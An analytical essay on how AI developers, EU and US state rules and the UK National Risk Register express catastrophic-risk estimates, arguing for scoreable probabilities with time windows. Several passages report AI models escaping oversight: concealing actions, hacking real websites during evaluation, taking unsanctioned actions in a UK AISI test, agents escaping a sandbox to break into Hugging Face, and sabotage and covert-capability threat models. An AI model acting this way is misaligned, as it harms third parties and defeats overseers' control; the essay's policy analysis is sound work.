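| Anthropic's report, February 2026 | Varies by threat | Words such as "very low" | None |
| Anthropic's report, August 2026 | Catastrophic harm | "Low" for misalignment | A cut-off date for the models, but none for the harm |

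### What a threshold test can settle

A company can test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold because the model already exists. To find out whether it helps novices make a dangerous substance, researchers could give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless substitute task. The experiment might produce a result within weeks, and other researchers could repeat it.

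The probability of harm also depends on things this experiment does not measure, such as how many people would try. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.1% to 1%. If ten people make a serious attempt each year, the chance of at least one success that year rises from about 1% to almost 10%. If one person tries every ten years, the yearly chance rises from about 0.01% to 0.1%. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, although the risk with the model is almost 100 times as high in the first. The company would also need to estimate how often its safeguards fail and how many people a successful attack would hurt.

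A company can still act on a threshold without these estimates. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. But a company could apply every threshold correctly without telling readers how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

Some thresholds are also hard to check. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches double its usual rate for reasons that probably relate to automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a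 gain of about 81-fold.

That is unusually precise, but the rest of the definition leaves more room for argument. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it, and it only has to be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. An earlier version of the policy described the test as compressing two years of progress into one. In the list of changes on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reports that readers found the wording unclear because it could have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified the wording in April.

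Such corrections are useful, but they make it harder to compare reports over time. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August report.

The research organisation METR later reviewed the August report's section on automated research, with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If well-informed reviewers can say only that a crossing is "plausible", the threshold is harder to check than its numbers suggest.

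### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than its framework because they rate the risk itself. On its policy page, Anthropic describes them as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The February report gave these ratings:

| Threat | Harm that concerns Anthropic | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | A higher risk of future catastrophe | Very low but not negligible |
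| Automated research | A disrupted balance of power, or catastrophes that AI systems initiate | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Catastrophic harm | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Damage potentially far beyond that of COVID-19 | Low, "but with substantial uncertainty" |

The summary that contains these ratings has no numerical ranges for the words and no dates. The order of the ratings is also unclear, because "very low but not negligible" might mean a higher risk than "very low" or the same risk with a reminder not to ignore it. Directly after the table, Anthropic writes that risks are "low for each of our priority threat models", which include the three it just called "very low".

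METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's partial definition of "very low but not negligible" for two older models. Anthropic meant that the models posed no "significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that would add significantly to the chance of a later catastrophe. This clarifies the kind of event Anthropic had in mind, but readers must work out what "significant" means for both the probability and the size of the contribution.

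The rating for new weapons is better in one respect, because it gives the uncertainty separately from the level of risk. Readers can tell that Anthropic has less evidence for this rating than for the others, but not whether "low" means 1% or 10%.

Even if Anthropic replaced the words with percentages, the meaning of "catastrophic" would still make its risk estimates hard to test. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company explains in a footnote that it uses the term in its "plain meaning" and deals with the specific thresholds in laws such as California's in separate documents. If criminals used a model to make a weapon that killed 5,000 people in one city, this would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Under Anthropic's, one reader could call it catastrophic, while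 another could disagree because global systems had survived intact.

The other obstacle is how Anthropic measures sabotage. An AI model commits sabotage if it tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic says it prioritises sabotage that would cause a very large increase in that risk, such as a "50%+ proportional increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

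How much risk a proportional increase adds depends on the starting probability. A 50% increase would raise a 1% chance of catastrophe to 1.5% and a 20% chance to 30%, adding 20 times as much risk in the second case. Anthropic does not give the starting probability for this example. It concludes that the expected harm from such sabotage is about half that from the catastrophes themselves, which is correct but leaves both amounts unknown.

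Outsiders also could not check the increase from outcomes. Suppose investigators find that a model hid a flaw in some safety software. If no catastrophe follows, the flaw may still have raised the chance of one from 20% to 30%. If a catastrophe does follow, it might have happened without the flaw. A probability that the model would tamper with the software would be much easier to score, because investigators could establish that it had done so.

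The time window also matters because the consequences of sabotage may come long after the act. One route that Anthropic considers is a model leaving a hidden weakness in code to help a future model. The first model could do this in March and the later one could exploit it years afterwards. A reader who assumes that each rating lasts until the next Risk Report would know the period in which the tampering could occur, but not how long afterwards its consequences would count.

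Anthropic also tries to separate its own contribution to risk from that of the rest of the industry. It describes the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the risk that would exist if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. Both are sensible to consider when deciding how a company should behave, but neither is the chance that a catastrophe will happen in the world as it is. The first is a marginal risk, which no outcome can test, and the second describes a hypothetical industry.

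The February report comes close to a conditional statement. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in checking their work. It would consider it "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. An auditor could at least check which situation is closer to the truth. If Anthropic attached a probability range to each phrase, the auditor could also see how much the risk should have risen as the company gave its models more independence.

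### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has since raised its rating for this kind of threat through small changes in wording. In an April 2026 update on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. It had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively concealed things. In August it changed the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios.

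The ratings show that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, but not by how much. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 0.1% to 5%. The definition of the event also changed. In February the threat included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic had renamed it "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and excluded honest mistakes. A narrower event should be less likely, all else being equal, so under a fixed definition the risk may have risen more than the two ratings imply.

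The August report has a more explicit structure than February's. According to thezvi, Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned models despite safeguards. It then divides misalignment into types and treats the risk from each type as the product of three factors: the probability that the type exists, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would not prevent.

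This formula gives a number, but Anthropic states its main claims in words. It says its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive (showing up across a broad range of situations). If they do, it says, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

On the US intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. "Somewhat likely" isn't on the scale, but 60% would be a reasonable guess, which leaves 40% of the harm unmitigated. Multiplying 5–20% by 40% gives 2–8%, before accounting for how much harm such a model would do. Anthropic concludes that the risk is low, so it presumably has much smaller numbers in mind or thinks that the expected harm is small, but readers can't tell which from the wording.

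According to thezvi's restatement of Anthropic's reason for the change, the claims imply that the risk is very low, but "in an abundance of caution" Anthropic assesses it as low rather than very low because of increased uncertainty. Greater uncertainty can legitimately raise a probability, so this reasoning need not confuse probability with confidence. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the chance of a disaster is 0.1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the real figure is 2%. The weighted average is 0.29%. If new incidents make the analyst only 70% sure of the lower figure, the average rises to 0.67%, so the probability to score more than doubles even though neither estimate has changed.

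Publishing the probability and the confidence separately would have been clearer, because readers of the new rating can't tell a modest change in probability from a large loss of confidence. The August report did state a loss of confidence separately when assessing an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios reports that Anthropic wrote it was "less confident" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models' capabilities.

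A catastrophe would be strong evidence that the risk was higher than Anthropic thought, though even "very low" risks sometimes come about. A lack of catastrophes is almost no evidence about whether either rating was right. If "very low" meant a 1% chance over six months and "low" meant 5%, six months without a catastrophe would favour the lower figure by only 99 to 95.

An outsider also couldn't count cases of misalignment, because under a definition that thezvi quotes from the report, "misaligned computation need not be observable". A model that schemes internally while giving a harmless answer would still count as misaligned. This definition is reasonable for researchers who worry about hidden motives, but it would make a poor resolution criterion.

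The claims behind the rating are easier to test. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to get around oversight without leaving evidence, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Researchers could therefore refute a central part of the argument by showing that a model can plan and carry out a long task without its monitors detecting it. The "low" rating could still be correct, since a model might have that ability and never use it to cause a catastrophe.

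Incidents can also test how well monitoring works. thezvi objects that Anthropic failed to notice 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended access to the internet, including three in which it hacked real websites. The company found them only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. This weakens an argument that relies on noticing bad behaviour, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic would miss a model trying to cause a catastrophe.

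A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced a more useful number. The institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

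Anthropic could have predicted beforehand that this would happen in no more than 5% of such runs. If that were true and the runs were independent, the chance of nine or more cases in 43 runs would have been at most about 1 in 4,000, so the result would have clearly contradicted the prediction. The runs shared a model and a task, so they were probably not independent, but the result would still have counted against the prediction. Describing the risk of catastrophe as "very low" did not provide a comparable test. The April update's section on observations that could change its assessment would be a good place for such predictions, provided that Anthropic gives rates and dates.

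A rating also needs to state which safeguards it assumes. In February Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges over eleven months with those filters off. A probability that applies only with the filters on would not have covered these exchanges, although the contractors were not necessarily dangerous and the figure does not count attempted attacks.

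### METR's objection to the February evidence

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered by its risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the rating but found that the report did not adequately support it.

Anthropic's models had already reached top marks on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic reasoned that if the model couldn't do that, it was not close to automating research.

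The question specified a fairly clear event and a time window, which the risk rating did not. But the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. Even if everyone had chosen that option, they could all have thought the chance was very substantial, so their answers could hardly support a rating of "very low".

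Five of the 16 participants at first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

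METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, although it received only summaries of the conversations. It was concerned that the company followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so someone who had wrongly chosen the lowest option would not have had the same chance to reconsider. Staff could also read in the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and one table had questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

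METR's more basic objection was that AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it. If models did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress might still become fast enough to be dangerous. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would therefore not have covered all of the risk.

METR accepted the "very low" rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because people had used the model publicly for months without any credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Based only on the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" to the survey, or letting staff enter any percentage.

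Anthropic could adopt that advice with little effort, and it would gain dated forecasts from people who know its models well. After three months, the company could check whether the model was doing the job and calculate each person's Brier score. A survey of 16 people about one event would not show who was well calibrated, but a few years of such surveys might.

The terms of an outside review affect how much weight readers can give it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February section, although it made no redactions. It had the same power over the review of the August section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and again made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, METR says Anthropic had a right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic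 had used it. The November terms are better for anyone who rules on doubtful cases, because a company with a veto could suppress an unfavourable ruling.

### SaferAI's grades

METR examined particular ratings, while SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded whole frameworks. In 2025 it assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

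One group of criteria concerns risk tolerance, the highest level of risk an organisation says it will accept. A company gets some credit for describing its tolerance in words, more for attaching probabilities to described scenarios, and more still for giving numbers for both probability and severity. A fully quantified tolerance might read: "We will not release a model if we think it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing at least 1,000 deaths."

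The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices from the twelve frameworks. The lack of quantified risk tolerances was among the most widespread gaps, so companies could not fix it simply by copying each other.

The percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights. They don't measure safety, because a company could follow a vague framework carefully or ignore a precise one. The scores are also old for such a fast-moving field, and Anthropic has completely rewritten its policy since. The finding about tolerances is more reliable than the ranking, because a reader can confirm it by looking for the numbers.

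A tolerance is not enough without an estimate to compare it with. If a company promised to stay below 1 in 10,000 and then rated its latest model "very low", nobody outside could tell whether it had kept the promise. A company that chose both numbers would also be tempted to adjust the estimate until the model passed. Publishing the tolerance first and getting a separate estimate from someone outside the company would make this harder.

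### Why companies leave the numbers out

The reason companies give most openly is that the evidence is weak. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. In February, it added that ruling out its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". No company has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and both experts and superforecasters have made poor forecasts about AI.

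Companies could answer most of this objection by giving a wide range with low confidence, such as 0.01% to 1%. Anthropic's staff must already have some view of the probability, or they could not decide that a risk had risen from "very low" to "low". Companies also have much better evidence about precursor events, such as a model getting around a restriction, and could start by giving probabilities for those.

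A reader might see "0.1%" in a headline and never learn that it came from a dozen employees' guesses. But a rating of "very low" can give just as much unwarranted reassurance without ever being scored against outcomes.

Companies may also avoid publishing probabilities because of legal exposure, although their frameworks do not give this reason. Suppose a company publishes a 2% chance that its model will contribute to thousands of deaths, releases the model, and people die. Lawyers for the victims' families would quote the 2% in court. American judges sometimes assess negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, and the published figure would give them an estimate of that probability.

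Vague wording gives a company only partial legal protection. A company that calls a risk "not negligible" has already shown that it knew about the risk, and Anthropic's August report contained admissions, such as the one about the contractors, that could be at least as awkward in court as a percentage. A carefully reasoned estimate might even help a company show that it took the danger seriously. Still, a lawyer could reasonably advise against publishing the number. A company could reduce this problem by giving its estimates confidentially to a regulator or an outside evaluator to score later, although the public would then have to trust the scorer.

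Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish probabilities. The first to publish a 1% chance of catastrophe might look more dangerous than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's models are riskier, and its honesty could drive away customers and investors. Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while others carry on, the least careful companies may set the pace of development. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

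Anthropic got bad publicity in August even though it had avoided numbers. Axios ran a headline about rising AI risks after the company changed one rating by one word. If the probability had risen only from 0.1% to 0.2%, publishing those numbers might have led to a calmer story. The public would have had a strong interest in knowing about a rise to 5%. A company benefits from vague language mainly when the real probability would alarm people, which is also when readers most need to know it.

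The commercial objection is strongest when only one company gives an estimate. If every developer had to estimate the chance of the same event over the same period, no company would stand out merely for giving a number. Companies might still understate their risks, but a regulator could compare their estimates and ask why two similar models had very different figures.

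## What laws and codes require companies to state

The EU, California and New York each require some of what is needed for comparable risk estimates, but none makes every developer estimate the chance of the same event over the same period. The EU's code calls for companies to give a probability and a severity, and separately to forecast when their models will reach a more dangerous level. California and New York define a catastrophe in numbers but do not call for estimates of how likely one is or by when it might happen.

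### The EU accepts "moderate" as an estimate

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission describes these companies as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

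For each systemic risk, a company that signs must write scenarios, model how the harm could come about, and "estimate the probability and severity of harm". None of the company frameworks in the previous section gives both. But the estimate may be in words, and the Code gives three examples of acceptable formats:

- a score such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a risk matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"
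- a risk matrix entry with a percentage range and a range of damage in euros

The first example does not separate probability from severity. The second does, but the Code does not assign probability ranges to words, so each company can decide what "unlikely" means. Only the third gives numbers to score, and scoring them would still require a time window, which the Code does not request for these estimates.

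The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods". If most companies began estimating risks in numbers, the EU's AI Office could argue that an estimate of "moderate" no longer met this requirement. A company could reply that the Code lists "moderate" as an example.

Companies must also explain which risks they will accept, mainly by setting risk tiers, which resemble the capability thresholds in their own frameworks. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do. A company may add risk estimates but does not have to, so it can state its whole risk tolerance without giving a probability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must set the criteria in advance, which stops them from relaxing the criteria just before a release. They can still revise the framework if they record how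 and why.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment, and one of its examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can measure that accuracy only if it has made checkable statements and scored them, and a rating of "moderate" can't be checked. If events the company rated at 5% happened 15% of the time, it would know that its margin should be much wider.

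### A forecast of the next tier

The Code's most unusual requirement is that a company must estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and forecasts that the company produced with its competitors. The company must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) included a section for these estimates in a sample framework that companies can copy.

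Suppose a company's best model is in Tier 2 for hacking. In January 2027, the company gives a 25% chance of reaching Tier 3 by the end of June, 60% by the end of December and 85% by the end of 2028. If a model reaches Tier 3 in October 2027, the Brier scores for the three dates are 0.06, 0.16 and 0.02. One event settles all three forecasts, so they amount to a single test. But each company has several risks to forecast and must reassess its framework at least once a year, so it could build up a useful record.

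The Code would also allow "between mid-2027 and the end of 2028". That range is much harder to score, because a reader can't tell whether the company is 50% or 95% sure of it.

Even a good forecast of this kind is about what a model can do, not the chance of harm. The company can also influence the result, because it can delay training a model and usually decides whether the model has reached the tier. OpenAI, for example, has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule that out. A forecast should therefore specify whether such a precautionary decision counts as reaching the tier.

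### California's 50 people or $1 billion

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

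- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This defines severity much more precisely than the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic" does. The threshold for deaths is a twentieth of the UK register's threshold for a catastrophic event. Falls in share prices don't count towards the $1 billion.

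Some disasters would still be hard to classify. Thousands of small AI frauds that cost $2 billion in total would probably fall outside the definition, because no single incident would be large enough. The law also sets no date after which delayed deaths stop counting. In the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude, people made a few important decisions while AI did most of the work. If a similar attack caused $2 billion of damage, lawyers could argue about whether those decisions were "meaningful human oversight".

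The law is far less precise about probability. One company might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance "material" while another ignored it, and neither would know what period the chance should cover.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company could apparently comply by describing its tests and concluding that the risk is "low".

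SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This could discourage companies from publishing numerical estimates. If a company published "below 1%" when its staff had privately estimated 5%, the contradiction would be obvious, whereas if it published "very low", the state would first have to establish what that meant. An honest company has less to fear, because a careful estimate of 1% does not become misleading just because the disaster happens.

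Only the Attorney General can sue for violations of SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company can also be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to avoid precise promises. The campaign group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

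### New York's amended law

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, says the amended law closely tracks California's in many respects. The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so it has the same gaps on probability and time.

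New York requires companies to describe their frameworks "in detail" and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. More importantly, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use this power to ask for a probability and a time window in every assessment. California's legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to do the same.

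### OpenAI's answer to the new rules

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The document is both OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU Code, so it is a good test of how much the rules get a company to tell the public.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk covers a single incident in which a model plays a material part and more than 50 people die or property losses exceed $1 billion. Unlike California's definition, it doesn't mention serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI might still count the attack, because it presents the figure as an example of severe harm.

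OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, still in use, sets a much higher threshold, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A reader who sees a risk described as "low" therefore needs to know which definition OpenAI used.

OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability of harm from hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but it gives no numbers. It expresses its estimates as tiers where "appropriate and practicable", and these tiers describe a model's abilities rather than the probability of harm. It has not yet described any tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI will not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", which it does not specify.

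Some tiers are easier to check than others. A model reaches Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is useful because a company that compared each new model with the previous year's tools could find only a small increase every time while the total kept growing. Tier 3 for hacking is vaguer. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems that means.

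OpenAI gives no forecast of when a model will reach the next tier. The document's only deadlines are administrative, such as a yearly review and a 30-day limit for publishing material changes. OpenAI may well have given the EU a forecast, because the Code requires one in the full framework but not in the public summary.

### What regulators see and the public doesn't

The most useful estimates mostly go to officials, as the table shows.

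| What the company provides | Severity | Probability | Time | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates under the EU Code | Required, but words are enough | Required, but words are enough | Not required | AI Office, sometimes with a public summary |
| Forecast of the next tier under the EU Code | Not required | Optional | Required | AI Office |
| Assessment summaries for new models in California and New York | Numerical threshold in the law | Not required | Not required | The public |
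| Summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models, in California and New York | Numerical threshold in the law | Not required | Not required | A state agency, in confidence |

Under the Code, the AI Office receives almost everything without redactions. A company must tell the Office what conditions would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, which is a step towards a conditional statement. The company must usually update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with version numbers and a list of changes. An official could therefore compare old estimates with later events, even if the public never saw either. The Code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

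Incident reports could supply the outcomes needed to test risk estimates. Companies that sign the Code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The reports include dates, victims, the harm done and the chain of events, which is most of the information needed to score an estimate. A single death or breach can be enough to require a report, so the reports could also provide data on precursor events.

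The American laws cover fewer events. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Companies have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, with a shorter deadline if lives are in imminent danger. Both states exempt these reports from public records laws but will produce yearly reports with anonymised totals, California from January 2027 and New York from 2028.

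Outsiders could test some predictions even if they knew only the total number of incidents. Suppose five companies each publish a probability of having a critical safety incident in 2027. If the true total is zero, outsiders can score all five predictions. If it is one, they can check whether the five probabilities were reasonable as a group, but they can't tell which company had the incident. Timing could also make scoring harder, because California's report will cover incidents that officials have reviewed since the last report, so an incident in December might not appear until a year later.

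The definitions mattered in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Such an attack would fit much more easily into the EU's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has no minimum number of injuries or dollar amount.

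California sued OpenAI in November, citing the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Regular counts of such events would be very useful for testing forecasts about precursors, but the state introduces this one without saying what counted as losing control or over what period the cases occurred.

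## How government registers rate AI risks

The UK's National Risk Register gives a likelihood, as a percentage range, and a time window for most of the risks it lists. AI companies' frameworks almost never do this. The register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and is meant mainly for emergency planners, businesses and charities. Several entries concern cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier. But the government classes AI itself as a long-term problem and assesses it by a method that doesn't use percentages.

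### Five bands and two time windows

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 separate risks and eight linked ones. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen within two years for malicious risks, such as terrorist or cyber attacks, and within five years for all others. Malicious risks have a shorter timeframe because they can change much more quickly.

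The previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), explains where the estimates come from. For accidents and natural disasters, the department responsible for the risk uses data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, analysts consider what the attackers intend, what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are. Both methods produce a percentage chance that the scenario will happen at least once, which officials convert to a score from 1 to 5.

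The government uses one scale for both kinds of risk "to allow like-for-like comparison". But the same score implies different yearly chances, even if the chance stays constant throughout each window:

| Score | Chance within the window | Malicious risk, per year | Other risk, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 13.4% | Over 5.6% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13.4% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1.0% |
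| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.04% |

The scores can put two risks in the wrong order. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3, and an accident with a 6% chance over five years scores 4, although the attack is more likely in a given year (2.0% against 1.2%). Short windows make sense for cyber attacks, since nobody knows much about the tools hackers will have in 2031. The government could keep the short windows and print a yearly probability beside each score.

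The words for the bands can also mislead. The guide gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a "5–25% (4) (High) likelihood". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the new register gives a cyber attack on data centres the same range but describes it as "highly unlikely". Both descriptions are defensible, but someone reading only the words would think the two risks had very different probabilities. The top band gives very different probabilities the same score, because a 5 covers everything from 26% to near certainty.

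Officials also score severity from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider seven kinds of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. They base the overall score on the most severe consequences. Infosecurity Magazine reports that three new entries, for cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water companies and police systems, all have a "moderate" impact, which it describes as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. A data-centre attack might get that rating for its cost alone, and an attack on the water supply for the illness it causes. The rating alone doesn't show which kind of harm is expected, and a hospital, an insurer or anyone checking the rating afterwards would want to know.

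### Checking the register against events

An auditor could test the register by comparing the expected number of events with the actual number, but a few entries provide little evidence. The three new cyber attacks are rated at 5–25% each, so the expected number over two years is between 0.15 and 0.75. If the attacks are independent, the chance that none happens is 86% at the bottom of the band and 42% at the top, so two years without any of them would be consistent with either rate.

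More entries help, but the width of the bands still limits what the auditor can learn. Suppose a register contains 20 attacks and 20 accidents, all independent and all scored 4, and the auditor checks it after two years. For the accidents, 5–25% over five years becomes about 2–11% over two, so the 40 entries should produce between 1.4 and 7.2 events on average. There would be no events about 24% of the time if every true probability were at the bottom of its band, and ten or more about one time in six if every one were at the top. So any result from zero to ten is compatible with the published bands.

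The government could make this test much stronger without new research, because its departments already have a percentage before they convert it to a score. If they published "8%" instead of "5–25%", the auditor could add up the actual estimates. Officials have good reason to keep some figures about attackers secret, but publishing the exact chance of a flood seems unlikely to help anyone do harm.

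Links between risks make it harder to interpret how many entries came true. According to the guide, a national power outage can trigger a "domino effect" in water, communications and transport. One failure could therefore make several entries come true. If ten entries are independent and each has a 10% chance of happening, the expected number of events is one, and there is a 35% chance that none happens. If the ten would only happen together, because of a single power failure, the expected number is still one, but there is a 90% chance that none happens and a 10% chance that all ten do.

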